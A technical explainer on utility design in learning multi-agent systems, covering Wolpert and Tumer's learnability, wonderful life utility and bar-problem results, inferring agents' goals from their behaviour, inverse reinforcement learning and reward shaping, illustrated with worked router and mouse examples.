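That seems right for as long as the incentive lasts. But the 1999 definition makes a private utility part of the device's state, so there can be a real difference between the two descriptions. If the network charges router X a toll for using B, X goes back to its old behaviour when the toll ends. If the designer had instead written the same charge into X's code, X would have gone on avoiding B in the same situations.

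### Learnability

Wolpert and Tumer see two obstacles to choosing the private utility on which the learner will get the highest intelligence score. First, a designer can't raise the score at every state at once. Increasing a utility's value at one of a device's possible states raises that state's score, because it now ranks above more of the alternatives, but lowers the score of each state it overtakes. Second, it can be nearly impossible to predict which of two utilities an algorithm will learn better, even with full details of the algorithm.

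They therefore use a substitute called learnability, which compares how much a utility depends on the device with how much it depends on everything else. In simplified notation, equation 2 of the 1999 paper is:

Λ(U) = average of |U(own state changed) − U(actual)| / average of |U(others' states changed) − U(actual)|

The top line is the signal, which is the effect of the device's own behaviour, and the bottom line is the noise from all the other devices. As with the intelligence score, the analyst decides how to weight the alternatives, and the system's dynamics determine what follows from each one.

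Suppose routers X and Y both use B, so each packet costs 3. If X switches to A, the cost of its own packet rises by 1. If Y switches to C instead, the cost of X's packet falls by 2. X's own-cost utility therefore has a learnability of 1/2. The total cost changes by 1 if X switches and by 3 if Y does, so the total-cost utility has a learnability of 1/3.

Equation 3 is a version for tiny changes, called differential learnability:

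λ(U) = ‖∂U/∂(own state)‖ / ‖∂U/∂(others' states)‖

The numerator and denominator are each the length of a gradient, the list of rates at which U changes as each variable changes. This version doesn't need weights, but its value isn't meaningful on its own because it depends on the units. Measuring a device's state in millimetres instead of metres, for example, makes λ a thousand times smaller. Wolpert and Tumer therefore use λ in this form only to compare two utilities for the same device in the same circumstances.

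While a device is learning, noise makes it hard to tell whether its own action or another's raised its utility. Noise is still a problem after the device has learned all it can, because it has to act without exact information about what the others are doing. This can keep its score below 1, as it did for router X when it couldn't observe Y's choice.

Giving a device more information about the rest of the system reduces the noise. Equation 2 can reflect this, because the analyst can leave out alternatives that the device's information rules out, but equation 3 can't without changes. Neither equation covers everything that makes learning hard. For example, many algorithms slow down as the number of variables grows, and learnability doesn't explicitly measure this.

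### When learnability and factoredness conflict

A utility that depends only on the device's own state is perfectly learnable, because the noise is zero. In general, such a utility can't also be factored.

Wolpert and Tumer show this with two devices whose states are single numbers, x and y, that stay fixed after the start. World utility is the product, G = xy. A perfectly learnable utility for the first device can depend only on x, so let it be x itself. Raising x from 1 to 2 then raises G from 3 to 6 if y is 3, but lowers G from −3 to −6 if y is −3. If the utility were −x, it would conflict with G when y is positive instead. Any factored utility has to depend on the sign of y, which the first device doesn't control.

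The conflict doesn't arise for every world utility. If G were x + y, x would be both perfectly learnable and factored. But Tumer and Wolpert conclude in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a collective can't in general have both properties for all its agents. In the 1999 paper, Wolpert and Tumer suggest giving factoredness more weight as the system approaches an equilibrium, because the system might otherwise settle in the wrong place.

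### Wonderful life utility

World utility is always factored but often has poor learnability in a large system. Wolpert and Tumer's main alternative is the wonderful life utility:

WLU(ζ) = G(ζ) − G(ζ with the device's effects clamped to zero)

Clamping means replacing part of the worldline with fixed values. The part to clamp is the device's effect set, which contains every state of any device that would have differed if this device's state at time 0 had been different. The wonderful life utility, named after Frank Capra's film, is roughly the difference the device makes by existing.

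The clamped worldline is fictional, and could even be impossible under the system's dynamics. Wolpert and Tumer consider this an advantage, because one can calculate the utility from the actual worldline, the formula for G and the effect set, without working out how the other devices would have behaved if this one had been absent.

In the router example, X can't affect Y's choice, so clamping means removing X's packet and leaving Y's where it is:

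| Y uses | X uses | World utility | World utility without X's packet | Wonderful life utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| B | B | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| C | A | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| C | B | −3 | −2 | −1 |

When both packets go through B, X's packet costs 3 and adds 2 to the cost of Y's, so X's wonderful life utility is −5. The utility is therefore the negative of X's own cost plus the cost X imposes on others. Tumer and Agogino compare it to the tolls that the economist William Vickrey proposed, and to Groves' mechanism, a scheme of payments from economics.

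By Theorem 2, a system is factored if and only if each device's personal utility can be written as a function of G and the states outside the device's effect set, and increases with G. The wonderful life utility has this form because clamping removes everything the device can influence from the subtracted term, so that term is the same whatever the device does. In the table, the fourth column depends only on Y, and for each of Y's choices, X's options have the same order in the last column as they do under world utility. The result still holds if the designer clamps more than the effect set, but may not if the designer clamps less.

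Theorem 3 compares the learnability of the two utilities:

λ(WLU) / λ(G) = ‖D‖ / ‖D − D′‖

D is the gradient of world utility, G, with respect to the other devices' states, and D′ is the same gradient after clamping the device. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the device, so the two utilities have the same signal and differ only in noise. If the device is a small part of the system, clamping it hardly affects how the others influence G. D′ is then close to D, most of the noise cancels, and the ratio is large. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, the US economy, someone in Los Angeles has practically the same effect on gross domestic product whatever a particular resident of Peoria, Illinois, does.

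The theorem doesn't guarantee a ratio above 1. In the two-router network, X is half of the system. When X uses A, its wonderful life utility is −4 whatever Y does, so there is no noise. But when both use B, a switch by Y changes X's wonderful life utility by 4 and the total cost by 3, so the wonderful life utility is less learnable there than world utility.

The value used for clamping also matters. With G = xy, clamping x to 0 makes the subtracted term 0, so the wonderful life utility equals G. If x is 9 and y is 2, its differential learnability is 2/9. If the designer instead clamps x to 10, the utility becomes (x − 10)y and its learnability is 2, nine times as high. Wolpert and Tumer used zero for simplicity. Tumer and Agogino report that clamping to something close to a device's expected action usually increases learnability.

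### Results of the bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on the 168 bar agents. They used three reward rules and kept the learning algorithm and its settings the same. One rule was the equal split, which isn't factored. Another gave every agent the full world reward. The third was a wonderful life reward, the world reward minus what it would have been if the agent had stayed at home. If x agents attend the agent's night, including the agent itself, this comes to

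x·exp(−x/6) − (x − 1)·exp(−(x − 1)/6)

The first visitor to an empty bar receives 0.85 and the sixth visitor 0.03. A seventh visitor makes the night slightly worse and receives −0.03. With 132 visitors the reward is practically zero, because one more person makes little difference when the bar is already badly overcrowded.

This explains how selfish agents can reach the best arrangement, with six agents on each of six nights and everyone else on the seventh. Suppose 24 agents attend each night. An agent that moves to another night would raise its wonderful life reward from −0.058 to −0.052, because an extra agent lowers the total reward less when the crowd is larger. Under the equal split, the same move would cut its reward from 0.018 to 0.016, so it has a reason to stay. Once the agents reach the best arrangement, none can raise its wonderful life reward by moving.

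Averaged over 50 runs, both the world reward and the wonderful life reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but at very different speeds. With the world reward, the agents needed 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all nights counted equally. Wolpert and Tumer report that these times were 5 times and more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful life reward. That implies about 250 weeks in one case and fewer than 220 in the other. (Wolpert and colleagues, in an earlier account of the experiment, put the smaller ratio at "more than 4".)

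For the version in which all nights count equally, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer also give typical results at week 2,000:

| Reward given to each agent | Average world reward at week 2,000 | Weeks until the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 |
| World reward | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal split | 3.25 | Never reached it |

Learning to increase their own rewards made these agents spread out more evenly across the nights. With 24 agents on every night, the world reward is about 3.1, and moving any one agent to another night would raise it slightly. The maximum is 13.24, and even agents that picked nights at random would produce an average of about 3.50.

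The world reward fails for a different reason. An agent's reward rises when its action helps the whole system, but other agents' effects on that reward obscure its own. Suppose an agent becomes the sixth visitor on Friday, which adds 0.03 to the world reward. In the same week, another agent moves from a night with twelve visitors to one that is already packed, which adds about 0.13. The first agent's reward rises by both amounts, and it counts the whole rise in its estimate for Friday. Its wonderful life reward would include only the 0.03.

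Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in the version where only one night counts. The world reward worked well for small groups but less well as the group grew, while group size affected the wonderful life reward much less. The wonderful life reward also requires less communication, since each agent needs only the attendance on the night it chose, whereas the world reward depends on attendance on all seven nights.

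The wonderful life reward isn't strictly factored here, because an agent's pick affects the other agents' rewards and so their later picks, but the formula clamps only the agent's own pick. The results suggest that these knock-on effects are too small to matter in the bar problem.

### The learnability ratio

Wolpert and Tumer calculate that when agents spread evenly, the wonderful life reward is about 11 times as learnable as the world reward. The formula they print is

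√7 × (N − 7c) / [(N − 7c)(1 − e^(1/c)) + 7e^(1/c)]

ignoring the sign, where N is the number of agents and c is the best attendance for one night. With the experiment's own values, N = 168 and c = 6, this gives 22.9.

Working directly from Theorem 3 gives the same number. A night's contribution falls at a rate of 0.0549 per extra visitor when 24 agents attend, and 0.0613 when 23 do. The world reward changes at the first rate with the number of other agents on each of the seven nights. The wonderful life reward changes only with the number on the agent's own night, at the difference between the two rates, 0.0064. The first rate is about 8.6 times this difference. The length of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared components, so having seven nights instead of one multiplies the ratio by √7, giving 22.9.

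The formula gives 11.0 for N = 84 and c = 3, so the printed figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The error, if it is one, favours the world reward and doesn't affect the argument. The ratio describes one arrangement of the agents, but the measured speed-ups depend on everything that happens on the way to the best arrangement, so neither 11 nor 23 predicts how much faster the agents will learn.

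### Equal scores, unequal speeds

In any single week, the world reward and the wonderful life reward rank a bar agent's seven nights in the same order, so equation 5 gives the agent the same intelligence score for both. An analyst therefore couldn't tell from the agent's weekly scores which reward it was receiving. Yet using the wonderful life reward instead of the world reward cut the learning time from 6,500 weeks to fewer than 220.

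Wolpert and Tumer's behaviourist approach seems limited in what it can achieve, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. The theorems about factored systems describe how good a given history is, so they can ignore private utilities. But how quickly the system reaches a good history depends on which utility is private. A designer who treats all factored personal utilities as equivalent will judge the scores correctly but could misjudge the learning time by a factor of 30.

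Using the same settings for every reward may make the comparison with the equal split unfair, because the numbers a bar agent receives affect how random its picks are. This is less of a problem when comparing the two factored rewards, which differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's pick. The gap between any two nights in a given week is therefore the same under both. For example, if an agent leaves the crowd of 132 to become the seventh visitor on another night, each reward falls by 0.027. The temperature has the same effect on these gaps under both rewards, but the rest of the reward varies more from week to week under one than the other.

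Wolpert's 2003 theory uses a later definition of learnability that makes the effect on learning time easier to see. It divides the gap between the expected utilities of two actions by the typical size of the random variation in utility when the action stays the same. Suppose two nights differ by 0.03 in expected reward, and the reward for each typically varies by 0.3, so the learnability is 0.1. If the variations are independent, averaging over n visits divides them by √n, and it takes 100 visits to reduce them to the size of the gap. If the reward varied by only 0.03, the learnability would be 1 and a single visit would do. Making a utility ten times as learnable can thus cut the number of visits by a factor of 100. (Rewards in the bar aren't independent from week to week, so this is only a rough guide.)

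Wolpert shows that, with suitable scaling, the more learnable of two otherwise equivalent utilities typically gives a device a higher expected score. This result assumes that the learning algorithm gets better at choosing between two actions as their utilities become easier to tell apart. Wolpert argues that an algorithm that did not would be badly suited to its task. Although the theory is behaviourist, it still needs this assumption about what kind of learner is inside the device.

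A noisy learner with a well-chosen utility can do better than a perfect optimiser with a badly chosen one. Wolpert, Tumer and Frank simulated packet routing with learning routers that had wonderful life utilities and imperfect information. These routers achieved significantly better throughput than idealised routers that always knew the shortest path for their own packets.

### A utility that changes when a device receives it

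Deploying a utility can also change it from what the designer intended. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average of what would happen under each of the device's possible actions, weighted by how likely the device is to take each one, rather than what would happen without the device. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under certain approximations, no other utility of this general kind is more learnable.

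One test compared these utilities on a problem with 100 measuring instruments, each with a fixed error. Each instrument has an agent that decides whether to include it, and the aim is to choose a subset whose errors cancel out as nearly as possible. Over 200 time steps, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and agents that received world utility struggled to learn. A simple search that tried new combinations and kept the best one fell between the two. With 1,000 instruments, the aristocrat agents beat the search by a factor of up to twenty. Agents with the wonderful life utility gained much less from the extra instruments and improved only about as fast as random selection did.

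The aristocrat utility is difficult to use because it depends on how often the device itself chooses each action. Suppose router X picks A and B equally often while Y uses B. World utility is then −5 if X uses A and −6 if X uses B, with an average of −5.5. X's aristocrat utility is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the designer installs this function, X will learn to use A every time. The average then becomes −5, so the aristocrat utility for X's new behaviour is 0 for A and −1 for B. The function in X's memory no longer matches the definition.

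Tumer and Agogino call this a self-consistency problem. It does no harm in this example, since both versions favour A, and any version with fixed probabilities remains factored. But the designer may lose the extra learnability. Tumer and Agogino suggest either fixing the probabilities in advance or using a wonderful life utility, which doesn't depend on them.

### Leaders and followers

A device can meet all the conditions for deployment and still harm the system. Wolpert and Tumer built an example by changing the bar problem so that some agents are leaders with two followers each. Followers run the same learning algorithm as everyone else, but the rules make them attend whichever night their leader picks. World utility is the sum of one value for each group of three, taken from a table that covers every combination of nights, including those the rules make impossible.

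The simplest case has two nights, numbered 0 and 1. A group that attends night 1 adds 1 to the world reward, and a group that attends night 0 adds nothing, so every leader should pick night 1. A leader's true effect set includes its two followers. If the designer clamps the leader and both followers to night 0, the leader's wonderful life reward is 1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0, as it should be.

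Suppose the designer guesses wrong and clamps the leader together with another leader's followers. In the clamped worldline, the leader moves to night 0 while its own followers stay on night 1. The rules would never allow this arrangement, but the table has an entry for it, say 3. If the other group is on night 0, clamping its followers changes nothing. The leader's reward for picking night 1 is then 1 − 3 = −2, while its reward for night 0 is still 0.

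A competent leader will learn to pick night 0. The leader then scores 1 by the private utility the designer gave it, but only 1/2 by world utility, the lowest score possible with two options. The problem is the private utility, which isn't factored because its subtracted term now depends on the followers, whose choices change with the leader's, so a better learning algorithm would only make the leader settle on the wrong night sooner.

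The full experiment used seven nights and a table that Wolpert and Tumer designed to produce the worst result when the guessed effect sets left out the leaders' own followers. With randomly guessed sets, the world reward started low and got worse. At week 500, they switched on an outside correction, a form of macrolearning. A program used past attendance to estimate which agents' nights were most strongly correlated, then put each agent's two closest matches into its effect set. The world reward jumped almost immediately and then reached its maximum. When Wolpert and Tumer filled the table at random and applied the correction at week 2,000, performance dropped briefly before also reaching the maximum. Without the correction, performance stayed the same after week 2,000.

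The correction program used only attendance records and required no information about what any agent was trying to do. It treated followers in the same way as leaders, although changing a follower's utility had no effect on the nights anyone attended. But it worked by rewriting private utilities, and the experiment made the followers fairly easy to find. Every leader had exactly two followers, the same number the program looked for, and the followers copied their leader perfectly. The method also requires some variety in the agents' behaviour. If every agent had settled on one night and never tried another, the attendance records would have contained no correlations to identify the followers.

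## Identifying a utility by how the device responds to change

For his learnability result, Wolpert assumes that a device chooses better when its information makes its options easier to tell apart. He uses a formal version of this assumption to describe what makes part of a system a utility-maximising agent, whatever that part's code or memory contains. "Private utility" therefore has its looser 2003 meaning here.

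### Moves, contexts and worldviews

A device's move, x, is what it selects, and its context, r, is the state of everything it doesn't control. Together they determine the device's private utility and the world utility. For router X, the move is A or B and the context is router Y's choice. A move can also be a rule for responding to the context, such as "use A if Y uses B, and otherwise use B".

The worldview, n, is all the information the device uses to determine its move, and nothing else. It may include observations, past rewards, commands from outside, built-in biases and sometimes the formula for the private utility. Wolpert defines it by its effect on the device's moves, using three conditions:

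1. Any change in n changes the probability of at least one move.
2. Given n, no other variable W makes a difference to these probabilities. In symbols, P(x | n, W) = P(x | n).
3. Among the variables that meet both of these conditions, n is one that would give an ideal guesser the best expected performance. Without this condition the move itself could count as the worldview, because it predicts itself perfectly.

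A log file that never affects the router's choices is therefore outside its worldview, even if the file is in its memory. A bar agent's worldview comes from its seven estimates and its temperature. Even these contain more information than the definition allows, because adding 1 to all seven estimates would not change any pick probability.

### Ambiguity

The worldview usually leaves the context uncertain, so each move could lead to several values of the private utility. Ambiguity measures how well the values for two moves are separated. Draw one possible value for each move, independently, and subtract one from the other. The ambiguity is the cumulative distribution of the difference:

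A(y; U, g; n, x₁, x₂) = P([g₁ − g₂] × sgn[U(x₁) − U(x₂)] ≤ y | n)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the values of the private utility g drawn for moves x₁ and x₂, and U is a ranking the analyst uses to judge the moves. The sgn factor makes the difference positive when the private utility favours the same move as U. Low ambiguity is good because the difference is then rarely negative or small.

Suppose router X's private utility is the total-cost utility, and its information gives a 40% chance that Y uses B. If X uses A, its utility is −5 when Y uses B and −6 when Y uses C. If X uses B, the values are −6 and −3. As before, B is better on average, so let U rank B above A. Now suppose X gets new information that cuts the chance of Y using B to 10%:

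| Utility of B minus utility of A | Probability at 40% | Ambiguity at 40% | Probability at 10% | Ambiguity at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

At each value, an ambiguity is the running total of the probabilities to the left of that value. The new information lowers the ambiguity at every value until both totals reach 1.

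Because the draws are independent, Y may be at B in one draw and at C in the other. Independent draws suit a learner that tries one route at a time and never learns how the other route would have turned out.

### The first premise

Wolpert's first premise is that if new information separates the moves more clearly in the direction of U, the device's choices will be at least as good by U as before. In symbols, for two worldviews nₐ and n_b:

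If A(y; U, g; nₐ, x₁, x₂) < A(y; U, g; n_b, x₁, x₂) for every pair of moves, then CDF(U | nₐ) ≤ CDF(U | n_b).

The sign < means the first function is never higher than the second and is lower for at least one y. CDF(U | n) is the cumulative distribution of U over the moves the device might pick with worldview n, so a lower CDF means better picks. In the example, X should use B at least as often after it gets the new information. If it picks by the bar agents' exponential rule at temperature 1, and its estimates match the averages, its use of B rises from 80% to 93%.

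Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no rule about how information affects choices holds for every learning algorithm. If we swap the two outputs of the program that uses B 80% of the time and then 93%, the new program receives the same information, but its choices get worse as the information improves.

Wolpert wanted an assumption that would exclude as few algorithms as possible. The premise therefore applies only when the whole distribution of differences improves for every pair of moves, so it often gives no prediction. Suppose the designer doubles every value of X's total-cost utility while Y uses B 40% of the time. Differences of 2 and 3 become 4 and 6, which helps, but −1 becomes −2, which raises the ambiguity at −2. The premise gives no prediction for this change, although the exponential rule would raise X's use of B from 80% to 94%.

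Wolpert accepts that the premise may fail when an algorithm's built-in assumptions fit its problem very poorly, as if someone had chosen the problem to defeat it. For example, a router whose program wrongly treats high readings as low ones would do worse with clearer readings. The premise can also fail when the worldview affects the algorithm itself. If the message that tells X about Y also contains a command to pick at random, X's choices may get worse even though its ambiguity has fallen.

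### When the device doesn't know its own utility

A bar agent receives rewards but not the formula that produces them. In principle, calculating its ambiguities would require averaging over every private utility it might have, weighted by how likely each is. Wolpert calls choosing such weights "a fraught exercise".

The second premise avoids it. Let s be the actual design of the system, including the device's private utility. The premise assumes that, averaged over the worldviews s is likely to produce, the device behaves as if its ambiguities had been calculated with knowledge of s. This is exactly true if the worldview contains the formula and affects the device's moves only through the ambiguities. Otherwise it is an approximation, which works because a device's data usually contain enough information about its utility. For example, if router X's record contains values of −5 and −6 after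 using A, they can't come from the own-cost utility, which always gives −4 for A.

The approximation fails if something forces the same uninformative worldview on the device regardless of its utility. For example, if a fault erased X's record every night, X would behave the same way under any utility the designer installed.

Changing a device's utility also changes what it does while learning, and so changes the data it later gathers. Wolpert adds a third premise to cover this. If a new utility would help the device choose better from data gathered under the old one, and both utilities rank its moves in the same order in every context, then the device should also do better using the new utility from the start.

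### From an assumption to a test

Wolpert uses the premises to predict how well agents will do with the utilities a designer gives them. The premises might also help an observer identify the utility a device already has. Wolpert doesn't propose this use, so the test that follows is an extrapolation from the 2003 theory.

The observer needs a change that separates the moves more clearly under one candidate utility but not under another. Suppose router Y always uses B, and X knows this. An engineer changes the equipment so that sharing B raises the cost of Y's packet to 10 instead of 3, then waits for X to learn about the change. If X uses the exponential rule at a temperature of 1, the two candidates lead to different results:

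| X's private utility | Costs of A and B before | X's use of A before | Costs of A and B after | X's use of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | 4 and 3 | 27% | 4 and 3 | 27% |
| Total cost | 5 and 6 | 73% | 5 and 13 | 99.97% |

A third router might pick A at random, with a fixed probability of 73%. Before the change, it would look just like the total-cost router, but afterwards it would still pick A 73% of the time.

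A shift towards A doesn't prove that X minimises the total cost. X might minimise its own cost plus w times the cost of Y's packet, and any positive w would shift it in the same direction. To estimate w, the engineer could vary the extra cost that sharing imposes on Y until X uses A and B equally often. Using A costs X's own packet 1 more than using B, so if X uses them equally when the extra cost to Y is 2, w is 0.5.

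If X doesn't respond, the result is harder to interpret, because X may give no weight to Y's packet, may not have learned about the change, or may have an algorithm for which the premise is false. The premise also requires only that choices get no worse, so a router with a fixed rule satisfies it for every utility. A useful test therefore has to look for an improvement. Such a test has an advantage over the intelligence score, because a constant utility gives every device a perfect score but can't explain why a device changes its choices.

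### Discovering Agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a full procedure based on a similar idea. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

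Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it 30%.

```
      +-------------- terminal --------------+
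      |                                      |
      v                                      |
 [rule for D] <----- [rule for X]      [rule for U]
      |                   |                  |
      v                   v                  v
      D  -------------->  X  ------------->  U
   (choice)           (position)         (cheese)
```

The bottom row shows what happens in one trial. Above each variable is its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, the one for X is how slippery the ice is, and the one for U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. The procedure has four steps:

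1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and change each variable and each mechanism.
2. To find out whether one item affects another, hold everything else fixed, change the first and watch the second. Draw an arrow if the second responds.
3. Look at each arrow from one mechanism to another. Label it "terminal" if the response continues when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything further along, but stops when the second mechanism's variable no longer does.
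4. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D, classify D as a decision and U as a utility. Variables connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse learns to choose left. It has no reason to do so if its choice no longer affects its position, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal. The mouse also learns to choose left if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slips. But it stops responding to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so position is only a means to the cheese. Watching the mouse choose right in the original set-up would not show which of the two it is after, because being on the right and getting the cheese usually go together.

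The mouse must be able to learn about each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and measures the mouse's choices once they have settled.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, which is much stronger than Wolpert's first premise. A bar agent that still picks some nights at random breaks this assumption but can satisfy the premise. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

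### Which system has the utility

The result depends on what the analyst counts as the system. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once learning has stopped. A bar agent that is still learning can pass the test by itself, whereas a router with a fixed rule can pass only together with whoever writes that rule.

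The procedure can also mistake separate devices for one agent. In one example, a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a serious limitation for collectives, because in a team game every device has the world utility as its private utility. The procedure would identify two routers that both minimise the total cost as one agent.

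Conversely, the procedure finds two agents inside a single actor-critic learner. One component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and the other, the actor, uses these predictions to pick an action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, but a coarser diagram of the same system shows one agent pursuing reward.

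Leaving out a variable can also change the result. If the diagram of the mouse omitted the cheese, the procedure would label position as the utility. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent always depends on a choice of reference frame. It takes an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to reach it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* but distinguishes kinds of adaptation. A thermostat does not adapt, a self-driving car adjusts to road conditions, and a robotic gripper updates its policy after each success or failure.

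Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that any goal can be made more specific. A mouse that heads for cheese may be after this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. An experimenter can answer each of these questions by changing the cheese and watching the mouse. But the list of questions has no natural end, so any result is relative to the alternatives the experimenter thought of testing. That makes the measurement incomplete without making the individual answers subjective.

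### How much experiments can reveal

Once the alternatives are settled, changing the environment can reveal a lot about a device's utility. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It might find only x rewarding, or it might also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be rewarding too.

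An experimenter who can make any action lead to any square can measure all the rewards. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares, many pairs at once, to find the best and worst squares. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying on some other square and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds show where that square's reward lies between the two extremes. Each of these experiments halves the uncertainty for every square at once. With 100 squares, it takes seven experiments to find the best square, seven to find the worst, and another seven to determine all the other rewards to within 1% of the range.

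Some uncertainty about the rewards remains after any number of experiments. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change what the agent does. Experiments also cannot rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, since it fits any behaviour.

The method also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Some agents instead maximise reward plus entropy, as in one description of the bar agents. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which of the available environments to test next. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations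 than the alternatives to learn an equally useful reward. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's temperature, but if the observer has it wrong, the guarantees still hold with an extra error.

### Beliefs and hidden goals

Knowing a device's utility may not be enough to predict how it will respond to a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its present patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The AI's internal model of the disease might imply that the first treatment will help 20% of these patients and the second 80%. Another model that fits the same observations implies 80% for the first and 40% for the second. An observer who knows that the AI is trying to help as many patients as possible, but not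 which model it uses, can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Testing the device in more environments narrows the range of models it might have. But if the device learns only that something has changed, not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. The same is true if the device is pursuing a substitute for the utility the observer measures, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related. An experiment to identify a device's goal therefore also has to control what the device knows.

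With that control, an experiment could settle the earlier question about the router whose utility routine checks a stored bit. An engineer could give the router a way to set the bit, make sure its planning program has this information, and watch whether the router sets it.

These experiments on a device's surroundings do not show what its memory contains. A router with a table of the best route for every combination of costs would respond to new costs exactly like a router that calculates a utility. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related objection to several accounts that describe agents from the outside, including Kenton and colleagues', arguing that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it.

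To find a private utility in the 1999 sense, the engineer would also have to experiment on the memory. If one stored number seems to be the weight on Y's packets, the engineer can change it from 0 to 1 and see whether X starts avoiding B in every situation where sharing would raise the total cost. In the router with the table, changing one entry would affect only one situation.

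## Why the same behaviour fits many utilities

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a device's reward function from its behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would make its policy the best. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the best policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had in mind using the inverse problem to help machines acquire skills by observing an expert, and to help scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

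A device's behaviour usually fits many reward functions. If router X always sends its packets through B instead of A, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A would explain this, but so would any positive multiple of these rewards, or a reward of 0 for both.

The same problem arises when a device's choices affect its later options. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function R to explain a policy π. For every action a,

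(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P_a and P_π are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the device takes action a and when it follows its policy, respectively. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the device would collect from there by following its policy. The condition therefore requires that switching to action a for one step never leads, on average, to more valuable states. If R is zero everywhere, every state has a value of zero, so the condition holds for any policy.

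To get a single answer, Ng and Russell look for the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must be between −1 and 1, this gives router X a reward of 1 for B and −1 for A. The rule excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the router's behaviour supports such a wide margin, because a router with stored rewards of 0.1 and 0 would make the same choices.

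### Reward shaping

Even a reward function that looks quite different from the original can lead to the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a change called potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

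Suppose a packet starts at a hub. A device can send it straight to its destination or through a relay. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potentials be 2 at the hub, 10 at the relay and 0 at the destination, where the history ends.

| Move | Original reward | Amount added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to destination | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Hub to relay | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Relay to destination | 6 | 0.5 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |

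With the original rewards, the direct route is worth 4 and the relay route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. Shaping raises the reward for the first step towards the relay from 0 to 3, but lowers the reward for the second step from 6 to −4. The direct route is now worth 2 and the relay route 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. Both values have fallen by 2, the potential of the hub, so the direct route is still better by 1.

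The relay's potential cancels because the device gains 0.5 × 10 on the way in and loses 10 on the way out one step later, when losses count for half. The same happens at every state between the start and the end of a history. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any change to the rewards apart from shaping and multiplying them all by a positive number could alter the best policy in some environment.

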